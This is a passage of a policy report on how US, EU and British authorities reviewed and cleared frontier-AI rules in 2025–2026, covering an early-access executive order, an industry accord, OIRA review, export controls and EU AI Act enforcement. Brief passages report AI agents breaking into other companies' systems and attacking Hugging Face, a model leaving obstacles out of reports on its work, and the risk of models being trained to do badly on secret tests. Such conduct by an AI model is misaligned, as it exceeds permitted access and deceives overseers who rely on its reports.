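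CSIS objects that the order puts political judgment ahead of technical expertise by giving Wiles, the chief of staff, a role in designating models. This somewhat overstates her role. The order names the chief of staff, acting through Cairncross, as someone to consult on section 3 as a whole, but the sentence on the NSA's determination names only Cairncross.

The 30 days count back from the date on which the developer plans to give the model to other trusted partners, such as banks or power companies that want to fix their systems early. Many reports incorrectly described them as a period before public release. If a developer plans to release a model to partners on July 1 and to the public on September 1, the government could have it from June 1, three months before the public. The order has no rule for developers without a partner stage, but presumably the 30 days would then count back from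 the public launch.

Thirty days is also a maximum, so a developer could offer five days and still take part, unless the unpublished framework sets a minimum. Developers and officials choose the trusted partners together. Frazier and Rozenshtein worry that this lets officials favor some companies over others, since a company outside the group would be less prepared for attacks that the new model makes possible.

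The licensing clause limits only section 3, and section 5 preserves the powers that agencies already have by law. The Commerce Department could therefore impose export controls on Claude Fable 5 ten days after the order without contradicting it. That episode isn't a fair test of the early-access scheme, because the agencies still had seven weeks left to design it.

### Did the review dilute the measure?

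Sean Cooksey, a former counsel to Vice President JD Vance who now works at BGR, considers the draft and the signed order substantially the same. He called the shorter window "a minor win" for the tech industry, but thought Sacks had delayed the order and lost the larger fight, because the president signed nearly the same document. CSIS found the texts "largely similar", and *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) described the draft as nearly identical.

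Sacks called the change a "game changer" in a post reported by MLex's *White House advisor Sacks calls 30-day review period 'game changer'* (2026). He argued that AI companies could now comply without delaying new models. He had a personal interest in presenting the result as a victory, just as supporters of the draft had an interest in presenting it as intact. But a comparison of wording can miss his point, because the length of the review is only one number in the text but accounts for most of what a developer gives up by taking part.

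Shortening the review period counts as dilution because officials did it to win over the president and the industry. It is less clear that the change made the public less safe, since a voluntary scheme protects nobody if developers stay out. In a hypothetical case where two developers would accept a 90-day review and six would accept a 30-day review, testers would get 180 days in total either way, but the shorter review would cover four more companies. Nobody has published participation figures that would show whether the shorter period drew in more developers.

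A shorter government period also helps partners such as hospitals and banks, whose own period comes after it. A 90-day period would have kept them waiting three months for a tool that could find flaws in their systems. But a complicated test that needs 60 days can't be finished in 30, and a developer has little reason to wait for it.

Sacks described a second limit that does not appear in the text. He wrote that participants in the talks had agreed to cover only models with a "meaningful step-change in cyber capabilities", such as Mythos, and to leave out small updates, such as Claude Opus 4.7 to 4.8. NewsBusters' *Sacks Sets Record Straight* quotes him and a similar statement from the White House science office. The NSA's threshold, which is classified, determines whether this understanding holds. If the director set it high enough, the scheme could cover only one or two models a year, and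 outsiders would not know why the others were exempt.

The largest weakening probably came before any draft leaked. The licence Hassett suggested would have let the government refuse a release, while the May draft only let it look at models that developers chose to share. The cut from 90 days to 30 was small by comparison. However, the licence was only a suggestion and may never have had enough support to become a formal proposal.

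### The unpublished framework

The agencies had until August 1 to finish the framework. On August 3 the White House said they had met the deadline, but it would not disclose the framework's contents. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the tests and thresholds were classified but the framework itself was not. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft.

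Officials planned to discuss the framework with industry partners the next day, according to *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (CBS News). The White House would not say when companies would start using it. Many details were still confidential on August 7, when *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* (Tucker, 2026) described the new process.

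It makes sense to keep the tests secret because a developer that knew the questions could train a model to do badly on them and so stay below the threshold, and a foreign government could learn which attacks worry the NSA. Officials could publish the rest of the framework without revealing the test questions, including how long reviews last, who receives the results and what happens when the agencies disagree.

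Secrecy also makes it hard to judge the order's effect. Three companies that the government might review saw a draft, but smaller developers and outside researchers couldn't check whether the terms favoured those companies. CSIS said in June that the order might change little, because most large developers already had voluntary testing agreements with the Commerce Department's centre. The Congressional Research Service also raised a practical problem with funding, since the order relies on existing budgets and the Treasury had not specifically requested money for its clearinghouse in the 2027 fiscal year.

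### The September accord

By September, concern had shifted from how people might use the models to what the models might do themselves. OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that their agents had broken into other companies' systems. On September 29, Trump had lunch with technology executives, and six of them signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The signatories were Sundar Pichai of Google, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Greg Brockman of OpenAI. Microsoft, which the White House had invited to the May ceremony, did not sign.

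The companies committed to "four layers of controls and audits", including internal evaluations, audits by an outside firm and reviews by their boards, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. They also promised to work to ensure that their systems do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", as quoted in Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it appears to have no legal force.

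Under the June order, a government agency examines a model before its developer shares it, while the accord leaves most of the review to people the developer chooses. An auditor hired by the developer examines the company's controls, and the company's directors review the result. The accord covers more, because a board can look at training and internal use as well as release. But a developer that dislikes its auditor can hire another, whereas it can't replace the NSA as reviewer under the order.

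On the same day, Trump also signed an executive order telling agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" where the law allows, according to El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?*. The order did not change the early-access scheme. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reported that Vance used the occasion to praise the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them.

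### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on October 4. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs it. The other leaders are Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, Emil Michael from the Pentagon, and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. They report to Trump and Wiles. None of them leads the Treasury, the NSA or CISA, the three bodies that designed the early-access framework, though the NSA is part of the Pentagon, where Michael works.

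The Force coordinates federal policy and the government's dealings with AI companies. It has 120 days to study AI's risks and opportunities and recommend what role the federal government should have, according to RedState's *Trump’s 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026). RedState is a partisan conservative site, and Trump's announcement gave no timetable, so the figure warrants some caution. The period would end on February 1, 2027, if counted from the announcement, or about a week or two later if counted from the first meeting in mid-October.

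At that meeting the members adopted a charter and commissioned a study from the president's science council. The study is to cover AI's risks to computer networks and vital infrastructure, the dangers from biology and other technology with both civilian and military uses, and how to control models and assign accountability for them. Clayton said the members had also agreed on a way to ensure that companies implement the accord. In an interview reported by MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*, Kupor went further and suggested that auditors could report to company boards while the government kept the ability to verify compliance and take enforcement action. He pointed to existing product-liability and corporate-responsibility laws. Trump had ruled out new federal regulation, so those laws may be all that the Force can use.

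On December 3, members of the Force met representatives of the companies that had signed the accord. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) relays the dates from a White House statement:

- By December 31, 2026, the companies are to form an internal team, hire an external auditor to monitor model safety, and announce a process for internal controls. The controls should ensure that models do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways.
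- By January 31, 2027, they are to have minimum standards for those controls. They "will aim" to have an independent committee of the board meet by the same date to review compliance with the accord.

These dates make the accord easier to check, since an outsider can at least ask a company in January who its auditor is. The White House statement includes no penalty for missing the deadlines. An auditor hired on December 31 would have one month before the board committee meets, which is probably enough to examine a company's written procedures but too short to test how they work during a long training run.

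If the 120 days run from October 4, the Force's recommendations are due the day after the deadline for the first board reviews. The Force's members would then have to judge self-policing with little evidence of whether it worked.

### Who could stop the measure at each stage

| Stage | Formal veto | Effective veto |
|---|---|---|
| Early ideas, April and May | President | Opponents of licensing in the industry and the White House |
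| Planned signing, May 21 | President | Sacks, if Trump would otherwise have signed |
| Signing, June 2 | President | Large AI companies as a group, over the length of review |
| Cyber threshold | NSA director | Probably the NSA director |
| Design of the framework | Treasury, NSA and CISA, if all three had to agree | Unclear; the White House controlled publication |
| Review of a particular model | Developer, which may decline to take part | Developer, unless officials use or threaten another power |
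| The accord | Each company | Each company |

Sacks had limited influence on May 21. He held no White House office and could not have stopped the order if Trump had wanted to sign it. Twelve days later, he took part in the discussion, and Trump signed. At most, Sacks could delay the order and reopen its terms, and he used that power to get a shorter review. Bessent and Wiles could not veto the order either, but they could bring the proposal back to the president, which turned out to matter more.

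The companies' position in June fits the bargaining model in which a proposer asks for as much as reviewers will accept. Trump wanted industry support, and a voluntary scheme needs participants, so officials had little to gain from proposing an access period that the leading developers would refuse. But the companies did not get the 14 days some had wanted. Several also preferred an order to no order, which weakened any threat to withdraw.

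After the Fable 5 shutdown, developers were less free to decline in practice than they were formally. That same month, before the framework existed, OpenAI limited its first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Officials could make such a request without the order, and the order gives developers no right to go to court if officials ask for more than 30 days.

The Force has no known power to stop a release or penalise a company that breaks the accord. Its recommendations can still influence what the government does next, and they will draw on the science council's study. Sacks was co-chair of that council when he intervened in May. If he still holds the post, he will help write the study, and this time Bessent and Wiles can read his objections before the president decides.

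## How United States agencies clear binding rules

Executive Order 14409 took effect when the president signed it, but its early-access scheme is voluntary for developers. An agency that wants to compel a company usually needs a regulation, which has the force of law and takes much longer to make. President Biden's Commerce Department started two such regulations for frontier AI, one on reporting and one on exports, but neither binds anyone today.

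### From draft to publication

Significant regulations must pass through the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), a small unit of the Office of Management and Budget. Its procedure comes from Executive Order 12866, which President Clinton issued in 1993. The usual path has five steps:

1. An agency drafts a rule under a power that Congress has granted.
2. OIRA decides whether the rule is significant. The agency can argue, but OIRA has the final say, as the Center for Effective Government, a watchdog group, explains. For a significant rule, the agency submits the text, a statement of need and an assessment of costs and benefits.
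3. OIRA circulates the draft to other departments and White House offices. The agency answers their comments or changes the text.
4. OIRA clears the draft or returns it for reconsideration, unless the agency withdraws it first.
5. The agency publishes the rule in the Federal Register. If the rule is only a proposal, the public comments on it, and the agency later sends a final version through OIRA.

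An agency that wants to act quickly can issue an interim final rule, which takes effect before the public has commented. The Commerce Department has done this several times to control exports of AI chips.

OIRA has 90 days to review a draft rule, and the budget director can extend that once by 30 days. If OIRA hasn't returned the draft by then, the order allows the agency to publish it. But the agency's head can request more time, with no upper limit. Few agency heads will publish a rule that the president's staff are still reviewing, so in practice they request more time and OIRA keeps the draft past the deadline.

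Executive Order 12866 used to exempt independent regulators such as the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which Congress had made partly independent of the president. In February 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14215, which changed the definition of "agency" so that these regulators must also submit significant rules for review. Regulation Writers' *EO12866 amended by EO14215* has the combined text. The Federal Reserve's monetary policy remains exempt. If the FTC wrote a rule about AI companies' safety claims, White House staff could now delay it. The Commerce Department was never exempt, so the change did not affect its AI rules.

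### What the record shows about delay

The Administrative Conference of the United States, an independent agency that studies government procedure, commissioned the researcher Curtis Copeland to measure how long OIRA's reviews take. From 1994 to 2011, reviews took 50 days on average, and no year's average exceeded 62 days. The average review lasted about as long as the median AI model has stayed at the top of Epoch AI's capability index. A rule that starts as a proposal needs two reviews.

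According to ACUS (2013), the average review time then rose to 79 days in 2012 and 140 days in the first half of 2013, and nearly two dozen of the reviews completed in 2013 had taken more than a year. The 140-day average probably overstates how slow OIRA was in those months, because a rule under review since 2011 counts in the year it clears.

The 2012 presidential election may explain part of the delay. The Center for Effective Government's *Shining a Light on Office of Management and Budget Rule Review Abuse* cites a Washington Post investigation in which seven current and former officials described politically motivated delays of up to a year. The rules affected included one to protect workers from silica dust. The Center campaigns for stronger regulation, but the timing in Copeland's data fits the officials' account. Copeland's figures are too old to show how fast OIRA works now.

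The same written procedure can also produce different kinds of review. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Rulemaking* describes OIRA as a "counselor" to agencies under Clinton and a "gatekeeper" under George W. Bush, although Clinton's order applied under both presidents. An agency planning an AI rule would learn more about the review it faces from knowing who runs OIRA than from reading the order.

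It is harder to measure how far agencies avoid review or soften their rules to get through it. Jennifer Nou, in *Agency Self-Insulation under Presidential Review* (2013), describes ways an agency can make review more difficult for the White House, such as splitting a large rule into several small ones or issuing guidance instead. Nina Mendelson and Jonathan Wiener examined such tactics in *Responding to Agency Avoidance of OIRA* (2014), but there is little evidence of how common they are. Softening is even harder to detect. If an agency's lawyers expect OIRA to object to a demanding clause and remove it before submitting the draft, a count of the changes made during review will miss the removal.

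### A collector of knowledge or an unaccountable veto

Cass Sunstein, a law professor who ran OIRA from 2009 to 2012, defended the office in a Harvard Law Review article (Sunstein 2013). He argues that its main job is to collect knowledge scattered across the government, and that cost-benefit analysis takes up less of its time than critics suppose. When a rule is late, it is often because another department has raised a serious concern. On an AI export rule, for example, Commerce knows the chip trade, but the State Department knows which allies the rule would offend, and the Energy Department's laboratories know what the chips can do for a weapons programme.

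Lisa Heinzerling, also a law professor, headed the Environmental Protection Agency's policy office early in the same administration and came away with a much more negative view. In her account, OIRA treats its deadlines as optional, and its staff may ask an agency to request the extension that OIRA wants. Agency officials often can't find out who in the White House objects to a rule, so it can fail without anyone publicly rejecting it.

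Both were insiders with a stake in the dispute, since Sunstein had run the office and Heinzerling had lost arguments there. Their accounts are more compatible than they seem, because an office can collect useful comments from five departments and still let a sixth delay the rule anonymously. Copeland's data support Heinzerling on deadlines. Outsiders mostly can't check either account of where objections come from, because the comments departments send one another usually stay private.

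### The 2024 reporting proposal

In September 2024, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which also runs export controls, proposed requiring quarterly reports from companies that planned, within six months, to train a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Owners of very large computing clusters would also have had to report. BIS could then have asked about safety test results and how companies protected their model weights, but the rule would not have given the government power to stop a model.

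The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) based its proposed reporting rule on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law, and on Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. Public comments closed on October 11, 2024, 101 days before Biden's term ended. BIS didn't finalize the rule in that time, and Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day in office. BIS doesn't appear to have issued a final rule since. A proposed rule has no legal force, so developers don't have to submit reports to the government under it.

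Nothing public indicates that OIRA or another department blocked the rule. The need for comments and a second review made it more likely that time would run out, but the new president's decision ended the rule. Revoking the order did not change the statute, so Trump's officials could have completed the rule if they had wanted to.

### The AI diffusion rule

Commerce had more success, at first, with its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. The rule required licences to export advanced AI chips to most of the world and, for the first time, to export the weights of the most advanced models. The control on weights had a direct safety purpose, because anyone who holds a model's weights can run it without the developer's safeguards. The rule sorted countries into tiers, with 18 in the most favoured one, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance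 Guidance*.

Opponents attacked the rule before it was published. In early January 2025, Ken Glueck of Oracle, who had evidently read a near-final draft, predicted that it would shrink the global chip market for American firms by 80%, according to Dealbreaker's *White House Tries to Tighten AI Export Controls Amidst Industry Outrage* (2025). The Biden administration published it anyway, five days before leaving office. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo allowed 120 days for comments and hoped the next administration would use the comment period. It ended on May 15, the day most companies had to begin complying, so Trump's officials could decide what to do with the rule before it had much effect.

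| Date | What Commerce or Congress's auditor did | Status of the rule |
|---|---|---|
| January 13, 2025 | Commerce put the rule into effect | In force; compliance due from May 15 |
| May 13, 2025 | Commerce announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it | In force but unenforced |
| February 26, 2026 | Commerce sent a replacement to OIRA | Unchanged |
| March 13, 2026 | OIRA announced that Commerce had withdrawn the replacement | Unchanged |
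| May 12, 2026 | The auditor found the old rule still legally in effect | Unchanged |
| November 19, 2026 | Commerce's new rule took effect | Rescinded |

*Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026), the Government Accountability Office's (GAO) response to Senator Elizabeth Warren, concluded that Commerce's promise to rescind the rule was not yet a final action. But GAO found that the instruction not to enforce the rule was final and applied to everyone, so it counted as a rule itself, and Commerce should have sent it to Congress before it took effect. This is a clear example from AI policy of an agency avoiding the normal procedure, since a press release had most of the effect of a repeal. The decision did not restart enforcement, but the law firm Pillsbury advised exporters to assess their exposure because the government has five years to pursue violations.

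By June 2026, companies were asking BIS whether it still enforced older limits on selling chips to Chinese firms' subsidiaries abroad, and BIS said it did. Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, argued that Chinese companies had very likely bought such chips legally and at scale because BIS had never written down what it was enforcing. *US says ban on AI chip shipments applies to Chinese firms*, in The Independent (Uganda), reports his criticism and Nvidia's reply that its sales had followed the clarified rules all along.

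The change of president decided the fate of the diffusion rule, and review at most influenced its wording. The industry's objections were much the same in January and May 2025, but different officials were hearing them. ABC News' *Trump administration rescinds curbs on AI chip exports to foreign markets* attributes the rule's reversal to complaints from technology companies and foreign governments, which had not persuaded Biden's team.

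The failed replacement is better evidence about review, because the president stayed the same. Tom's Hardware's *US gov't revokes controversial AI hardware export rule* describes a draft that offered quick approval for shipments of up to 1,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips and required buyers of 200,000 or more to invest in American AI infrastructure. Commerce withdrew the draft after 15 days at OIRA. The article suggests that officials disagreed about it, while an American official told Reuters that it was only ever an early draft. However, *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026), a post on the blog Chemical Facility Security News, notes that Commerce had submitted it as a final rule. Agencies don't normally submit rough drafts as final rules, so internal resistance seems the more likely explanation, though nobody has said who resisted.

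Eight months later, Commerce used its formal power to publish a rule that other offices had effectively decided it would issue. The rule restricts Chinese companies' use of advanced chips through data centres in other countries. BIS announced that it was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, as quoted in WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The law firm reads this as a sign of a split between agencies. It also doubts that BIS has the authority for the whole rule, because BIS had previously advised that renting out computing power was not an export and had asked Congress for a law on the subject. Christopher Padilla, a former Commerce under secretary, said it was unprecedented for the department to distance itself from its own rule, according to UA.News' *US restricts Chinese companies’ remote access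 to AI chips*.

The new rule also removed the control on model weights, as Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) confirms. No general licence requirement for frontier model weights has replaced it. Commerce can still act against a single model, as it did with Claude Fable 5 in June.

### How disputed export licences reach a decision

Once a rule requires a licence, departments can disagree again over each application. Under President Clinton's Executive Order 12981, *Administration of Export Controls* (Federal Register, 1995), these disputes move up to more senior officials on a fixed timetable. Clinton (1995) promised Congress that every application would be resolved or referred to him within 90 days.

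| Stage | How officials decide | Days allowed | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce refers the application | No decision yet | 9 | 9 |
| State, Defense and Energy review it | Each makes a recommendation | 30 | 39 |
| Operating Committee | The chair decides alone | 14, then 5 to appeal | 58 |
| Advisory Committee on Export Policy (assistant secretaries) | Majority vote | 11, then 5 to appeal | 74 |
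| Export Administration Review Board (cabinet secretaries) | Majority vote | 11, then 5 to appeal | 90 |
| President | The president decides | No limit | |

A fourth reviewing agency, for arms control, later became part of the State Department.

Two defaults keep a dispute moving. A department that makes no recommendation within 30 days is treated as having no objection, and a committee's decision stands unless someone appeals it within five days. If the Pentagon opposes a shipment of chips to a data centre in Malaysia and the Operating Committee's chair approves it, an official who merely dislikes the sale has to persuade an assistant secretary to appeal within five days. If that appeal fails, the official has to persuade the Defense Secretary to appeal again. These steps probably stop most weak objections, whereas under OIRA's procedure an objector can often get what it wants by waiting.

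Commerce has an advantage at every stage because it chairs all three bodies. The Operating Committee's chair can decide disputes without a majority, except on a few subjects. Under the 2018 export-control statute, published by govinfo, the committee may decide disputes about emerging technology, satellites and parts of jet engines by majority vote. The committee meets in private. A former chair, writing for the law firm Bass, Berry & Sims, acknowledged that this frustrates companies trying to predict which sales the government will approve.

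The timetable also has exceptions, such as pauses while officials check a buyer or wait for assurances from a foreign government. More seriously, it depends on Commerce to process the applications. Reuters' *US business lobby urges Trump to end new curbs on exports* (2025) reported that thousands of applications had stalled amid turmoil and near paralysis at the department. An exporter can't ship without a licence, so an unanswered application blocks the shipment just as a refusal would.

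A president can also settle the policy before agencies review any license application. In December 2025, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to China. Five weeks later, BIS switched to judging such applications case by case, according to its *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026). Officials could still oppose a particular sale, but Trump had already decided whether to allow H200 sales to China at all.

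### When the clock doesn't start

Commerce also keeps the Entity List, which names foreign companies that need a licence to receive American technology. State, Defense, Energy and sometimes the Treasury vote with Commerce on additions, which need a majority. The regulations, reproduced by CustomsMobile, allow appeals up to the president and require a vote within 30 days, but the 30 days begin only when the chair, who comes from Commerce, circulates a proposal.

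The case of Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company, suggests how much the chair's control over circulating proposals matters. American authorities suspect the company of diverting Nvidia chips to China, which it denies. On November 13, 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the Treasury, the Pentagon, the State Department and the Trade Representative's office had wanted to list it for months. "But Commerce has the pen," he said, according to The Straits Times' *Bessent blames US Commerce Dept over lack of export controls*. The Trade Representative has no regular vote, but the other three would have formed a majority of the five voting members. It is unclear whether any of them submitted a formal proposal. If one did, Commerce, as chair, effectively vetoed it by not circulating it; otherwise, they left a formal route to a decision unused.

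IBTimes UK's *Scott Bessent Reportedly Presses Lutnick Over Nvidia Customer* cites an Axios report that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick resisted the listing because it could worsen trade tensions with China. His department denied that Bessent had confronted him about it in the White House Situation Room. Lutnick may also have been carrying out a wider policy. Commerce had added no company to the list since October 2025, and Reuters' *Lutnick stalled Trump crackdown on diversion of Nvidia chips to China* reports that the administration had held off listing more than 100 companies that officials considered security risks. However, the same article says Axios reported that Trump had authorised a crackdown on chip diversion three times that year.

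Officials had pressed Commerce about Megaspeed since the autumn of 2025. The department moved to list the company on November 23, 2026, according to the conservative site Townhall's *Megaspeed Finally Put on Commerce Blacklist* (2026). Bessent had complained on television ten days earlier.

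## Review among authorities in the European Union, Britain and China

Most US federal rules for frontier AI have come from the executive branch, so a new president can drop them. The European Union imposed duties on developers by statute, which takes longer to pass and is harder to undo. British governments have discussed a statute since 2024 but have not introduced one. In China, several ministries issue rules jointly, and officials review chatbots before public release, mainly for political content.

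### Who had to agree in Brussels

Only the European Commission can propose an EU law of this kind. The department in charge first circulates its draft to other departments with an interest in the subject, and the commissioners then adopt the proposal together. The European Parliament and the Council, where the 27 national governments vote, must then approve the same text. Approval in the Council normally requires at least 15 governments that together represent at least 65% of the EU's population.

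The Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act set no specific duties for general-purpose models. ChatGPT was released while Parliament and the Council were still reviewing the text, and Parliament's June 2023 version added duties for such models. This review therefore made the law stronger than the Commission had proposed.

In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy tried to remove most of that addition. Their joint paper called for "mandatory self-regulation" through codes of conduct, with no penalties at first. France and Germany also had young AI companies to protect, Mistral and Aleph Alpha. The three countries have nearly half of the EU's population, well above the 35% needed to block a law, but a blocking minority must include at least four governments. They needed one more government, and the other negotiators had good reason not to risk them finding it.

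The compromise of December 2023 kept binding duties and fines. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. Developers can follow the code of practice to show that they comply. The code resembles what the three governments wanted, but it doesn't replace the duties.

### The Code of Practice, draft by draft

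The Act's duties for the riskiest models are brief. Developers must evaluate these models, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The code fills in the details, so whoever wrote it strongly influenced what the law would require in practice. According to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025), 13 independent experts drafted the code, with input from more than 1,000 companies, academics and other interested parties.

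Drafts of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice appeared in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025, and the final text on July 10, 2025, according to Freshfields' *The Final General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). The EU's AI Act had set a deadline of May 2. The AI Office and the AI Board, which has one representative from each member state, then had to assess the code, according to LexBlog. They judged it adequate on August 1, the day before the duties it covers began to apply.

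The first draft of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice asked for "sufficient" independent expert testing before release, without defining "sufficient". By March 2025, the draft required an outside assessment of a model's systemic risks before release, with some exceptions. Some participants wanted to drop the requirement, but *European Union publishes its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) notes that it remained mandatory in the final text.

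The requirement became firmer between the first draft and the third, in March, but the final version is narrower. It requires outsiders to test the model, but not to assess the systemic risks as a whole. An evaluator who tests the model on dangerous biology, for example, doesn't have to judge whether the company's argument for releasing it makes sense.

The encyclopedia entry *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes two exemptions from outside testing in the code's final text. A developer may skip the testing if its model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies with the code, or if it can't appoint a qualified evaluator. The first exemption relies partly on comparable benchmark scores, which could miss a real change. For example, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did about as well as its predecessor on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out obstacles when it reported on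 its work. The second exemption is reasonable while good evaluators are scarce, but it gives a developer in a hurry little reason to search hard for one.

Most of the relevant developers signed the code, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. A developer that doesn't sign has the same legal duties but must find another way to show that it meets them.

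### What the Commission can do since August 2026

Developers had duties for a year before anyone could enforce them. On August 2, 2026, the Commission gained the power to demand documents, evaluate models, order corrective measures and impose fines. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act enforcement phase begins* (2026) gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore be fined up to €600 million.

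The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the procedure. The Commission invited comments on a draft from March 12 to April 9, according to CMS's *European Commission Proposes Implementing Regulation for AI Act Enforcement Proceedings* (2026). A committee of national representatives gave a favourable opinion, and the Commission adopted the regulation on July 20, less than two weeks before the enforcement powers began.

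Article 5 of the regulation contains the strongest power over releases, a formal veto that no American or British tester has. In an urgent case, the Commission may order interim measures before it opens formal proceedings, including "preventing a general-purpose AI model from being made available on the market". There must be a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects, and initial evidence that the developer has broken the Act. The Commission doesn't need a vote in Parliament or the Council.

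The Commission's power to keep a model off the market has limits. Developers don't need permission to sell a model, so it goes on sale unless the Commission acts in time. Developers must notify the Commission of the most advanced models during development, which helps, but a notification doesn't show what the finished model can do. The requirement of a breach could also be an obstacle if a developer followed every procedure and still built something dangerous, although the duty to reduce systemic risk is broad enough that officials could usually allege a breach. An order that keeps a model off the market would not by itself stop an internal test like the one from which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

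The Commission's testers can get far better access than private evaluators who negotiate with companies. The regulation allows the Commission to ask for source code, model weights and everything an employee can see, and to require the developer to switch off logging so that the company can't watch what the testers do. When the Commission appoints outside experts, it must consider whether they have had contracts with any developer in at least the previous 12 months. This protects the experts' independence but could count against many of the most experienced evaluators, who gained their experience by working with developers.

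A developer gets at least 21 days to answer preliminary findings before the Commission can fine it. That minimum seems fair for a penalty, and the interim measures cover cases that can't wait three weeks.

Staffing may limit these powers more than the law does. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that judged the AI Office's projected staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. An office with too few technical staff might have to rely on the developer's own tests even though it has the right to run additional tests.

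### What the 2026 Omnibus delayed

The AI Omnibus, a package of amendments to the Act, delayed the rules for high-risk AI systems. These are mostly particular uses of AI, such as software that ranks job applicants or helps control a medical device. The Omnibus did not delay the duties on general-purpose models or the Commission's power to enforce them.

| Subject | Date on which the rules apply, after the Omnibus |
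|---|---|
| Duties on developers of general-purpose models | August 2, 2025 (unchanged) |
| Enforcement of those duties by the Commission | August 2, 2026 (unchanged) |
| Ban on AI systems that generate non-consensual sexual images or child sexual abuse material | December 2, 2026 (new) |
| High-risk systems | December 2, 2027 (delayed) |
| High-risk systems built into regulated products | August 2, 2028 (delayed) |

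Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) gives the new dates. Under the package the Commission proposed in November 2025, the length of the delay would have depended on whether technical standards were ready. Parliament and the Council settled on fixed dates, which make planning easier for companies but apply whether or not the standards are ready.

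Unusually, the default favoured the stricter rules, because most of the high-risk duties would have started in August 2026 if Parliament and the Council had failed to agree. Those who wanted a delay had to win over both before that date. They succeeded, which suggests that a start date written into law protects a safety measure only to the extent that its supporters are willing to defend it.

### Britain's missing bill

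A British minister who wants to introduce a bill first needs collective agreement, meaning the consent of the Cabinet or, more often, one of its committees. The minister usually writes to the committee's members and gives them a deadline for objections, and silence generally counts as agreement. If a department such as the Treasury objects and officials can't settle the dispute, it goes to the committee's chair and eventually the prime minister. Another committee decides which bills get time in Parliament. Once ministers have agreed, they must all defend the policy in public, even if they argued against it in private.

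In Britain, a government with a large majority often finds it harder to get departments to agree on a bill than to get the bill through Parliament. The House of Commons will usually pass it, and the House of Lords can delay most bills for only about a year. Cabinet papers stay secret for many years, so outsiders rarely learn which department blocked a proposal.

Labour promised in its 2024 manifesto to introduce binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful models. After Labour won, the King's Speech of July 2024, which sets out the government's plans for legislation, mentioned such rules but named no bill. Computing's *Government delays new AI Bill for six months* reported in early 2025 that ministers had delayed the bill until at least the summer. The bill would have required companies to give their models to the UK AI Security Institute for testing. One Labour source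 told The Guardian there were "no hard proposals", while another said a bill had been ready before Christmas.

The two anonymous accounts differ on whether the department had failed to produce a text or ministers had held back a finished one. Computing attributes the delay to fear of a backlash from the new Trump administration and worry that Britain would become less attractive to AI companies. The United States may therefore have come close to having an effective veto in 2025.

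The King's Speech of May 13, 2026 again left out an AI bill (Jones, 2026, *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda but no AI bill*). The government preferred to put AI measures into laws for particular sectors, according to DLA Piper's *UK the King's Speech 2026 cybersecurity at the forefront* (2026). One of the planned bills would let businesses test new products, including AI, in controlled environments.

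Andy Burnham became prime minister in July, but the policy did not change at first. His AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said in the autumn that he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". He argued that copyright law already made it illegal to develop a frontier language model in Britain. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) quotes the lawyer John Buyers, who thought Narayan was overstating the law. A developer that trains on unlicensed material risks a civil lawsuit, but that is not a ban on developing models.

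A larger problem with Narayan's argument is that British hospitals and banks can use the leading models, which come from the United States and China, regardless of where developers trained them. Copyright law may keep frontier training out of Britain, but it doesn't require anyone to test a model for dangerous hacking ability before British customers get it.

### The British position in December 2026

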